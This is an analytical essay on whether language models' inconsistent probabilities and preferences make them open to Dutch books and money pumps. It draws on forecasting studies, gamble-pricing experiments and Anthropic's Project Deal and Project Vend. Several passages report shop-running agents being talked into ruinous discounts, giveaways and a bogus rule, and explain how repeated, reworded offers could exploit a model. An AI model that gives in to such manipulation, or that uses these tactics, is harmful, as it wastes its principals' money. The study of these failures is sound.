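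Researchers have found few cycles when models choose among options with financial terms. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models chose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Their rankings were transitive, or very nearly so, and irrelevant features of the menu changed a choice only when the model was close to indifferent. The study covers quick choices between pairs of numbers, so it doesn't show how models rank moral options. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to pump a model, because the circular moral choices in the previous section came from questionnaires in which nothing was traded.

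### Treating answers as prices

Researchers often supply the missing trade by treating a model's answers as prices. This is easiest with probabilities. If a model puts the chance of rain at 0.6, they treat the model as willing to pay or accept 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), an early example, predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books and reported that ChatGPT was, because it failed to recognise when two sentences meant the same thing. The paper also describes a language with only four sentences: p, not-p, an unrelated sentence q, and "p or not-p". A model gives p and q a probability of 1/4 each and not-p zero. If the four probabilities must add up to 1, "p or not-p" gets the remaining 1/2, even though it is certain to be true. A bookmaker could then pay the model 50 cents for a bet that is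 certain to return a dollar.

The bookmaker argument works only if the number attached to a sentence is a degree of belief. It doesn't apply if the number is the model's chance of producing the sentence, because a speaker can believe a truism and still seldom say it.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking models for their probabilities outright. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee:

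profit = max over b of [ minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is what the bettor gains in outcome j. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the smallest gain across all outcomes as large as possible. If that smallest gain is above zero, the bettor profits whatever the stock does.

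In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between minus one and zero standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would fall between zero and one. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the whole range from minus one to one. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each half of the range, for about 0.2611 in all, and sells the model a third of a ticket on the whole range for about 0.2722. If the return lands inside the range, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. If it lands outside, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference, 0.01113 per unit staked.

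The profit also measures how far the model's probabilities are from being consistent. It is the smallest amount for which changing each probability by at most that much can make them consistent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the third by the same amount makes the sum correct.

The limit on total stakes makes the size of the profit meaningful. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no such limit and treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test, since a bettor with any guaranteed profit can make it as large as they like by raising all the stakes. One of its tests checks whether a model gives the same probability to the same event under different descriptions. Failing this test is the equivalent, for beliefs, of reversing a moral comparison when the wording changes.

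Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The mean guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from $0.002067 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to $0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy.

Random sampling explains little of this, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time. Irrelevant remarks mattered more. The model's incoherence rose when the person asking mentioned a phone battery at 70 percent, and rose most when they offered an uninformed gut feeling of 70 percent or expressed optimism. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 questions in a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared.

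Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade on these forecasts and that the profits they report measure incoherence, not financial returns. They add that the answers may not correspond to anything the model believes. A large profit therefore shows that a model's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but it doesn't show that the model could lose money unless someone has agreed to trade at those probabilities.

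Andrews and Sarkar see the calculation as a possible training signal, and *Rethinking LLM Confidence* describes a method that penalises a model directly for being open to Dutch books.

The same approach works for preferences. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, discusses money pump indices, which economists devised to measure how much money an adversary could in principle extract from someone whose purchases are inconsistent. Suppose a shopper pays $10 for one basket on Monday, when a second basket costs $9. On Tuesday she pays $10 for the second basket, when the first costs $9. A trader who could buy each basket at its lower price and sell it to her at the higher one would make $2. Such an index is above zero exactly when the purchases break the generalised axiom of revealed preference, the rule Seror used to look for cycles in moral ratings.

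Andrews also credits Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) with observing that models' inconsistent answers are directly exploitable, through Dutch books when the probabilities are incoherent and money pumps when the preference orderings are intransitive. Andrews and Sarkar list the same work among proposals for repairing such weaknesses. "Directly" is too strong for moral verdicts, because an adversary can learn from an intransitive ordering which swaps to offer, but the model still has to accept them and pay.

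### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A preregistered experiment from 2026 came closer to a trade by having models both choose between gambles and price them. It used pairs like those in studies by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the 1970s. One gamble in each pair offers a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. People often choose the safer gamble but put a higher selling price on the riskier one. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 stated which gamble they preferred and, in separate calls with no shared memory, the price at which they would sell each one. The 25,920 calls covered 36 pairs, three formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions.

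The main measure was how often a choice and a pair of prices, drawn at random from the model's answers, ranked the two gambles differently. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80 percent of the time but prices it higher 35 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The rate is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59 percent. Some of that could be noise from pairing separate answers. But the two percentages differ by 45 points, so at least 45 percent of the pairs must conflict, however the answers are paired.

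With the main format and the lowest reasoning settings, the average rate was 48.4 percent, and the unavoidable part was 34.2 percent. The highest reasoning settings lowered these to 30.7 and 27.1 percent. In most of the conflicts, the model chose the safer gamble but put the higher price on the riskier one, which is also the usual pattern in people. Conflicts were rare in the control pairs, where one gamble was better than the other. The models could evidently compare gambles, and had trouble mainly when one gamble had the better probability and the other had the better payoff.

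The write-up opens with an example about a small business that uses a model to sort sales leads. Lead A has an 80 percent chance of producing a $300 job, and lead B has a 20 percent chance of producing a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling A first but puts a higher selling price on B. A's expected value is $240 (0.8 × $300) and B's is $280 (0.2 × $1,400), so the example is wrong to describe them as equal.

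So a model that prices B higher is right on average. Calling A first doesn't conflict with that price, because the business can call both leads and may sensibly start with the more likely one. This flaw is only in the illustration. In the experiment, the model was asked directly which gamble it preferred, and choosing A would conflict with pricing B higher, whatever the two gambles were worth.

With the same numbers, an adversary might make money from such a conflict. Suppose a model prefers A to B when asked to choose, but values A at $240 and B at $280. The adversary starts with both leads and makes three offers.

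| Step | Model gives | Model gets | Why it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $260 | B | It values B at $280 |
| 2 | B | A | It prefers A to B |
| 3 | A | $240 | It values A at $240 |

The model has lost $20, and the adversary has both leads back and can start again. The model prefers A to B, B to $260, and $260 to A, which is a preference cycle with cash as one of the three options.

Nobody ran this loop. The models in the experiment named selling prices, but the loop's first step requires the model to buy. People often demand more for a thing they own than they would pay to acquire it, and a model that does the same might refuse to pay $260 for B.

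An adversary could profit once without that step. A model that already owns B would swap it for A and then sell A for $240, even though it would not have sold B for less than $280. This prediction uses only the kinds of answer the experiment collected, but it still assumes that the model would act on those answers in a real exchange.

### What a moral verdict could cost

A gamble has a natural price because it pays out in dollars. A bet on a moral verdict would be a ticket that pays $1 if, say, reading the teenager's messages is wrong. No event will settle whether it is wrong, so it is hard to see why anyone would pay for the ticket, however confident they were of the verdict.

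A Dutch book partly avoids the problem. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.51 both to the claim that reading the messages is wrong and to its denial. A bookmaker could sell it a ticket on each, for $1.02 in total, and pay out $1 without knowing which claim is true. But this gives the model no reason to buy the first ticket by itself, and if it considers the two together, it is being offered $1 for $1.02.

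A more practical price is the money an agent gives up to act on a verdict. Suppose a school has a model order its eggs and tells it to pay a little extra for better treatment of the hens. If the model pays one farm $4.20 a dozen when another charges $4.00, the school is paying 20 cents a dozen for the model's moral comparison of the two farms. Suppose the model also ranks three farms in a circle, because one gives the hens more space, another lets them outdoors and the third doesn't trim their beaks. A dealer who charges a fee for changing an order could then get the model to keep switching from one farm to the next, and the school would pay the fee each time.

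A model with an absolute prohibition may still be vulnerable to a money pump, even though no sum will persuade it to do what it considers forbidden. If a change of wording is enough to make the model classify its current plan as forbidden, an adversary can charge it to switch to another plan, and a model that will pay anything to avoid wrongdoing may accept a large fee. To complete the pump, a second change of wording would have to bring the model back to its original plan.

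Many of the verdicts that researchers have collected have no such price. The forum posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used describe quarrels that have already happened, and a model that first blames the narrator and then clears them has no option to exchange for another. Seror's study did have something like prices, because moving a rating used up units of a budget. But those units existed only within each round, and the model could not save them or spend them on anything else, so nobody could take them from it.

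### Models that buy and sell

Some models already make trades that people carry out. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. A Claude agent with a $100 budget then posted offers, haggled and closed deals for each employee in the office's messaging system, without asking the employee to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

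Anthropic had already let Claude run a small business from its office, in an experiment called Project Vend. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* cites other work on models that negotiate for people, summarise the information behind lending decisions and advise households on saving. Among these uses, a model's answer comes close to being a trade only when it negotiates. A household, for example, still decides whether to follow the advice it gets.

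In Project Deal, unlike in the questionnaires, an agent that agreed to a price committed its owner to pay it. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, some employees had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. An agent's judgement therefore affects the price in this setting, although the difference reflects bargaining skill and is not a sign of circular preferences.

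The market is weaker evidence about moral attitudes, because how an owner wanted the agent to treat other people made no detectable difference to the terms it accepted. One employee asked for an agent that would come across as nice and not as a haggler, while another wanted one that would negotiate hard and open with low bids. Instructions to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

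Anthropic says it did not make the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial, and it does not recommend deploying agents this way, without human approval. It warns that agents trading among companies may face very different incentives. The agent on the other side of each Project Deal sale was trying to get a good price for a colleague's belongings and had no reason to look for a cycle.

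## What a model can lose, and who bears the loss

The professor leaves the dean's office $60 poorer, but a chatbot whose moral verdicts form a cycle has no money of its own to lose. In Project Deal, too, the agents spent their owners' budgets. Anthropic reports that one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, but only because its owner had told it that it could buy one thing for under $5.

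Most chatbots have no money to lose, but the money-pump argument could still apply to them because, as Gustafsson insists, an agent can lose anything it cares about. Do the values a model expresses give it something to lose?

Suppose the model with circular verdicts on reading the teenager's messages, questioning the friends and taking the phone away also states, whenever asked, that as few people as possible should learn of a teenager's private affairs. It starts by recommending that one parent read the messages. It switches to taking the phone away, then to questioning five friends, and finally to having the parent and an aunt read the messages together. It accepts the last swap because two readers are still fewer than five friends, but it could have kept its first recommendation, which involved only one reader.

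This is a loss by the model's own standards, meaning an outcome worse than an available alternative according to the values the model expresses. When verdicts run in a circle, measuring the loss means comparing a plan with the soured version of the same plan, here one reader versus two, with everything else equal. Comparing the three plans with each other would count a loss before any adversary makes an offer, because whichever plan the model ends with, it judges another one better. The model has to rank the original and soured versions consistently, which a researcher could check by asking many times, in different words and in separate conversations. If the model often prefers two readers, the adversary hasn't clearly made anything worse by the model's standards.

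The souring must also be small. If the aunt's presence makes the model judge reading the messages worse than questioning the friends, it will refuse the last swap. An adversary can't scale down the aunt's presence the way a dean can lower his fee to a cent. But the adversary can use Gustafsson's remedy for indivisible losses and offer a plan with a small chance that the aunt walks in.

### Can a model lose anything if it cares about nothing?

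A sentence about privacy does not prove that the model that wrote it cares about privacy, since a model trained on the writing of people who value privacy might produce the sentence anyway. If nothing matters to the model, it is no worse off when a second reader sees the plan, and the adversary has taken nothing from it.

One reply is to describe the loss using only the stated values. Suppose a charity's charter requires it to keep its costs down, and its procedures lead it to pay two couriers to deliver one parcel. The charter has no feelings about this, but anyone can check that the charity could have followed it better. Similarly, a reader with the model's statement about privacy and a record of its swaps can see that, by that statement, it ended with a worse plan than one it had at the start. The reader doesn't have to settle whether the model has any feelings about either plan.

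This reply keeps the description of the loss but gives up part of the original conclusion. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. This criticism applies to an agent who wanted to keep it. If a system wants nothing, we can conclude only that acting on its verdicts defeats its stated values. The teenager has reason to mind that, since the teenager's messages now have two readers.

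The reply also makes the loss depend on which statements count as the model's values. If a model favours privacy in one wording and openness between relatives in another, the aunt's arrival is a loss by the first value and a gain by the second.

### A shop run by Claude

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to the part of its instructions printed in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model owned a vending machine, was to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. The shop's net worth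 fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME.

Customers talked Claudius into some of these losses. They persuaded it to issue discount codes, and it let many other people use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claude often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a customer's complaint that someone else had a discount code.

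That complaint is a moral argument with some merit. But Claudius could also have treated the two customers equally by withdrawing the first code. Instead it handed out another code each time, so each concession became a reason for the next. A shopkeeper with consistent values would lose money in the same way if he held to one fixed principle, that everyone should get the best price anyone has had.

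Claudius did reverse itself on discounts. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic's staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This was not a money pump, because nobody charged Claudius for changing its policy or left it with a worse version of the policy it started with. The customers profited from the discounts themselves, and would have profited more if Claudius had never announced the plan. Anthropic also names learning and memory as substantial problems for the shop, so Claudius may have lost track of its decision.

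Other losses had little to do with persuasion. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes, about 40 according to TIME, and sold most of them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without doing any research. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

Project Vend therefore shows that customers can talk an agent into losing money, but it does not demonstrate a preference cycle, because nobody found three options that Claudius ranked in a circle. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made Claude far too willing to grant requests. An agent that cares more about pleasing a customer than about the price of a tungsten cube is consistent when it gives the cube away.

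Claudius did badly by the standard in its instructions, and it seemed to accept that standard when it agreed to drop the discounts. If that agreement counts as an expressed value, the later discounts were a loss by its own standards. But Claudius owned nothing, even though it was called the owner of a vending machine, and the missing $200 came from the people who had funded the shop.

### What changed in the second phase

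Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a better-run business. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got a web browser, customer-tracking software, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, a procedure Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Prices and waiting times tended to go up. From October 2025 the shop made a profit every week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

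Claudius also got a chief executive, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash. Claudius then gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash's management.

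We can't tell from this whether Claudius became more consistent, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were new to it and tried both the old set-up and the new one. They talked Claudius into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). FlowingData quotes the newspaper's account of one method. The paper's director of data journalism told Claudius that it had broken a rule about disclosing someone's identity, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but all the prices dropped to zero.

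That trick fails Gustafsson's fairness condition because the reporter had information that Claudius lacked. It shows more about Claudius's gullibility than about the structure of its preferences.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a case closer to a real pump, in a shop run by Claude Sonnet 4. During a "Happy Hour", the agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After it also deducted $13 for his other orders, he had $48,987 of credit left. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000.

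The agent sold a dollar of credit for two cents but accepted it as payment at full value. If it had kept to both prices, a customer could have spent $1 on $50 of credit, spent that on $2,500 of credit, and spent that on $125,000 of credit. That would be a money pump, although the conflict is between two prices, not between moral verdicts. Nobody took it that far, and the $49,000 was credit, not cash. After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

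A shrinking balance is poor evidence of exploitation. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 and 77 hours for each business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money. Together they lost $2,742 and made 12 sales, and most had no customers who could have exploited them.

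### Losses without an adversary

Inconsistent verdicts can cause losses even if nobody tries to profit from them. Suppose a health department asks a model about two programmes in separate conversations. The model approves one that saves lives at $200,000 each, then rejects one that saves lives at $50,000 each as too expensive. The department follows this advice and spends $200,000 on the first programme, which saves one life. The second programme would have saved four lives with that money, if it could have used all of it at the same cost per life.

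In general, moving a sum M from a programme that costs c₁ per life to one that costs c₂ changes the number of lives saved by

M/c₂ − M/c₁,

which is above zero whenever the second programme is cheaper. Applying a single cut-off to every programme would prevent the department's mistake, because the model could never approve the dearer programme and reject the cheaper one. It would not guarantee good advice. With a cut-off of $40,000, the model would reject both programmes, quite consistently, and save nobody.

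The model's two verdicts only label the programmes, so they do not form a cycle. But the department acts on them, and three more people die as a result. This is a loss by the model's own standards if those standards include valuing every life equally and saving more lives for the same money. If the more expensive programme also prevents disabling injuries, there may be a good reason for both verdicts.

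Real spending on safety looks a lot like the department's. In *Value of a Life* (1981), Graham and Vaupel compared 57 life-saving programmes and found large differences in cost per life saved. They also found that, within a broad range, the value placed on averting a death usually doesn't change which policies are judged worthwhile. Tammy Tengs, John Graham and others later collected figures for 587 American measures in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

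In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and Graham estimated how many more lives could be saved by redistributing the money spent on 185 of these measures. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) reports their estimate as another 60,200 lives a year. In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs wrote that the existing spending of $21.4 billion a year saved about 592,000 years of life, and that the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years for the same money.

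One of Tengs's comparisons has the same form as the health department's. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would give the children another 192 years of life in total, while the plant workers would lose about three days in total.

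Heinzerling gives good reasons to distrust the total of 60,200. Of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study, 79 had never come into force. But Tengs said the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of all 185 measures, so it must have treated at least 59 of those 79 as though someone were paying for them. Tengs and Graham were therefore reallocating money that probably nobody was spending. They also left out every benefit except lives saved, which matters a good deal for environmental rules. The criticism about implementation doesn't apply to the comparison with sickle cell screening, since Tengs lists the emission rule as fully implemented.

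Different agencies, doctors and firms made these spending decisions separately, like the three people who each pay the dean $20. That would be a complete defence against a money pump, but not here, because the people who died early lost just as much as if one muddled official had made every decision. Likewise, we can say that advice from the health department's model led to three deaths without settling whether the model in one conversation is the same agent as the model in the other.

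### Moral theories followed through a series of choices

Following a moral theory correctly can also lead to a loss by the theory's own standards. In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Horton argues against theories that add up people's claims in some choices but not in others. Many people would let one person die to save a hundred others from losing both legs, but would not let anyone die to save any number of people from losing a finger. These theories fit both judgments because they add up smaller harms only if each is serious enough to compare with the larger one.

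Suppose a doctor can carry out only one of three rescues. Rescue A saves one woman from death, B saves 100 people from losing both legs, and C saves 10,000 people from losing a finger. The theory treats lost legs as comparable with death and lost fingers as comparable with lost legs, but lost fingers as too minor to compare with death. It therefore requires the doctor to choose B over A, because the legs of 100 people outweigh one life, and C over B, because 10,000 fingers outweigh those legs. But it also requires her to choose A over C, because no number of fingers outweighs a life. These requirements form a cycle, like the professor's preferences.

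The doctor is on her way to the dying woman when she gets the chance to switch to B, then to C, and then back to the woman, who will now survive only after an extra month of pain. The theory requires every switch. The woman ends up worse off than if the doctor had never switched, and nobody ends up better off. The doctor has paid nothing, and the chances to switch may have come up by accident.

A defender of the theory can reply that the rescues should never have been compared two at a time. While the doctor can still save the woman, lost fingers don't count beside her life. A doctor who knows what is coming should therefore switch to B and stay there. If the doctor doesn't know, the loss may be due to her ignorance rather than the theory, as with the buyer of the car with the cracked engine block.

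This reply avoids the loss, but it strangely makes the doctor's choice between saving the legs and saving the fingers depend on a woman whom neither rescue would help. The doctor should save the legs if she is still alive when the second chance comes up, and the fingers if she has died by then.

The doctor also has to apply the reply early. By the last switch, her only options are C and the delayed rescue. If she refuses the delayed rescue because a better one was available earlier, she lets the woman die to save other people's fingers, which the theory forbids. Gustafsson assumes in most of his arguments that options an agent can no longer reach don't affect what it is rational to choose now, and that is hard to deny in this case.

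Other theories involve no cycle but permit a choice that, repeated many times, leads to an outcome they forbid. Suppose a theory forbids letting one person die to spare any number of others a headache, but permits someone with a headache to run a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to the pharmacy. If a million people make the trip, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. On average, one person dies and almost a million lose their headaches. The theory would forbid that exchange as a single choice, but a chatbot could bring it about by consistently telling a million users that the trip is fine.

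The defender has a better reply this time. Each driver takes a tiny risk for their own benefit and could reasonably accept it, whereas in the forbidden choice one person dies for other people's relief. If the theory requires us to justify an act to each person separately, this is the relevant difference, and the death on the road is not a loss by the theory's own standards. Someone whose theory ranks outcomes by how many people die cannot give this reply.

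## How memory and foresight change exposure to repeated offers

A language model that remembers nothing between conversations might seem immune to money pumps. If an adversary makes each of three offers in a new conversation, no single agent seems to receive all three, so the case looks like the dean selling one swap to each of three people.

The school's egg order shows where this defence fails. Suppose the dealer makes three offers on three days, and the school's model handles each in a new conversation. On Monday it pays $5 to move the order from the farm that gives its hens more space to the farm that lets them outdoors. On Tuesday it pays $5 to move to the farm that doesn't trim beaks, and on Wednesday another $5 to return to the first farm. Each swap looked sensible in its own conversation, but together they cost the school $15 and left it with its original order. The same would happen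 if three clerks in one office each made one of the swaps.

The defence therefore depends on whether anything carries over from one conversation to the next. If an order, a budget or a plan does, repeated offers can leave its owner worse off. If nothing does, as when a model judges a new quarrel each time, the second offer cannot add to the effect of the first. If each conversation serves a different customer, the comparison with three people holds, because no customer has made the full cycle of trades.

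The school's loss is easier to cause when the model has no record of its earlier decisions. A model with a record of the week would detect on Wednesday that it was about to pay for the farm it had left on Monday, and might refuse. Without that record, it can't detect the loop or keep to Monday's decision. No context ever contains more than one $5 fee, so the losses don't accumulate in the model.

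Forgetting also makes the loss weaker evidence against the model. On Wednesday, the school's model had no memory of Monday, so the loss fails Gustafsson's fairness condition and may only reflect missing information. A fair test would describe the dealer's whole scheme at the start of every conversation.

### The model and the conversation

Goldstein distinguishes two candidates for the agent in such cases. The agent of the model would have the underlying model's beliefs and desires, whatever the prompt. The agent of the context exists only during a single continuous conversation, until another context replaces it.

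Goldstein's argument that language models are inconsistent concerns questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answers, and he sees no barrier in principle to consistency. Suppose a very powerful model has assigned 30 percent to A and 40 percent to B, which can't be true if A is. It could then be certain that 70 percent is the only answer for "A or B".

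With his four rankings, this would stop a money pump. Suppose the model holds A, the adversary offers C, then B, then A for a fee, all in one conversation, and each answer limits the model to the rankings that agree with it. The model accepts C with probability 0.6. Accepting rules out the ranking A, B, C and leaves the other three equally likely. Only one of those puts B above C, so the model then accepts B with probability 1/3. If it does, the only ranking left is B, C, A, and it refuses to pay for A.

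So the model never pays to return to A. It keeps A 40 percent of the time, ends with C 40 percent and ends with B 20 percent. In each case it gets the top option in whatever rankings are still open to it. If the same offers came in three separate conversations, it would trade all the way back to A 21.6 percent of the time.

This calculation describes an ideal agent of the context. Goldstein argues that such consistency is possible, but doesn't measure how often models achieve it. The closest evidence so far is Andrews and Sarkar's finding that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it answered all 14 questions in a single query. But that result is about probabilities, and the model wasn't offered a series of trades.

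If a model stays consistent within a conversation, its first answers also strongly shape its later ones. Goldstein notes that one model could produce many agents of the context, depending on how it answers the first questions. An adversary who chooses the opening question and its wording can influence which agent they deal with for the rest of the conversation.

Goldstein compares the agent of the context to a person with circular preferences who sticks to whatever they have already chosen. He leaves open whether the first choices give this person consistent preferences, or whether the preferences stay circular and the earlier ones prevent the later ones from having any effect. On the second description, the flaw remains and shows as soon as a new conversation begins.

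A money pump needs an inconsistent agent that lasts long enough to complete the cycle of trades. An agent identified with the model lasts long enough, but Goldstein doubts that anything so inconsistent has beliefs and desires at all. An agent identified with a single context has a better claim to beliefs and desires, but it may be consistent for as long as it exists. If the trades span several conversations, it is much easier to say that the school has lost something than to say which agent was irrational.

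### Offers repeated until the model accepts

A sampling model with Goldstein's four rankings accepts each of the adversary's three swaps with probability 0.6. An adversary who makes each offer once will usually fail to complete the loop. But after a refusal, they can open a new conversation and make the same offer again. Each swap then takes 1/0.6 offers on average, so a full lap takes

1/0.6 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.6 = 5 offers.

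About 95 percent of laps take no more than eight offers. With enough patience, the adversary always gets round.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so each new conversation has the same 0.6 chance of acceptance whatever happened in the others. It also assumes that the adversary loses nothing when an offer is refused, that an accepted swap binds later conversations, and that the fee is too small to change the odds.

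Replies to repeated offers are not independent if the software always picks the most likely answer, because the same offer in the same words then gets the same reply every time. In this example, no offer would need repeating, because the model would accept all three swaps at the first attempt and a lap would take three offers.

Independence can also fail because of how the offer is worded. Suppose the model accepts a swap 90 percent of the time under half of the possible wordings and 30 percent of the time under the other half. The average is still 60 percent, but an adversary who picks one wording at random and never changes it needs about 2.2 offers per swap on average, not 1.7, because they may be stuck with a wording the model usually refuses. They would do better to reword the offer after each refusal.

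Repeated offers also work against models with a consistent ranking. One such model ranks A above B and B above C, with equal gaps, and departs from this ranking only because of sampling. It accepts B for C and A for B with probability 0.6 each, and C for A with probability about 0.31. A full lap of trades takes about 6.6 offers on average, not many more than for the model whose most likely answers form a cycle.

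The adversary doesn't need three options. If a model has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to pay a fee for nothing each time it is asked, an adversary who keeps asking will get the fee after 100 requests on average. The adversary profits because an acceptance is binding, while a refusal doesn't prevent another request. A successful pump of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a model's preferences are circular.

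### How foresight stops one pump and feeds another

Philosophers had already considered a persistent exploiter, but they wanted a money pump that would work on an agent who never answers at random and who foresees the whole scheme.

Gustafsson explains how foresight stops the standard pump. The professor holds contract A and knows that the dean will offer C, then B, then A for a fee, and that he will stop if she refuses. She uses backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first. If she held B, she would pay to get A, so accepting B means ending with A minus the fee. She prefers C to that, so she would refuse B and keep C. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending with C, which she prefers to A, so she takes C, refuses B and pays nothing.

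A persistent dean can still get the professor's money. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), an earlier paper by Rabinowicz, describes an exploiter who repeats any offer the agent refuses. If there are three offers in total, the professor knows she will accept the last one, because it will always be for something she prefers to what she has.

If she accepts C first, she will next be offered B. Accepting B leads to her paying for A, while refusing it leads the dean to offer it again, and she will end with B. She prefers A minus the fee to B, so she would accept B at once and end up paying for A. If she instead refuses C first, the dean will offer it again. Accepting it then leads to B at the last offer, and refusing it leads to C, so she would accept it and end with B. Her first choice is therefore between A minus the fee and B. She prefers A minus the fee, so she accepts C at the first offer,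 knowing that she will end up paying for A.

A weak point in this argument is that the professor has to predict what she would do after refusing an offer that, by her own reasoning, she ought to accept. Someone who has just made that mistake might not trust herself to choose well afterwards, and then she couldn't rely on her predictions.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* uses a scheme called the Upfront Money Pump to avoid the problem. The dean first asks the professor for $20 to leave her alone with contract A. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C for A. The offers stop as soon as she accepts one.

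She reasons backwards again. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would take B. So if she refuses to pay, she ends with B. She prefers A minus $20 to B, so she pays $20 for the contract she already holds. By this reasoning she should accept each offer, and accepting any of them ends the scheme, so she never has to predict how she would behave after a mistake.

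Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show how large the payment can become. Suppose the professor would always pay one more cent to have A instead of B, B instead of C, or C instead of A, however much she was already paying. The dean can then plan a series of about 100 million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. The first offer would leave her with A for $1,000,000.02. She accepts it, so the dean never makes the others.

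One could object that the professor couldn't ensure that she kept A for free, because she couldn't control what she would do at the dean's last offer. Gustafsson replies that her circular preferences stop her from keeping A.

The Upfront Money Pump matters for models without memory because it needs only one acceptance, which can happen in a single conversation. The defence that no single agent meets all the offers therefore does not work against it. But the pump requires an agent that looks ahead. A model that judges each offer without considering later ones will refuse to pay for what it already has, refuse B, and then take C for free.

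| How the agent chooses | Standard pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer by itself | Pays and ends with A | Ends with C, pays nothing |
| Uses foresight | Ends with C, pays nothing | Pays and ends with A |
| Keeps to a plan to hold A | Keeps A, pays nothing | Keeps A, pays nothing |

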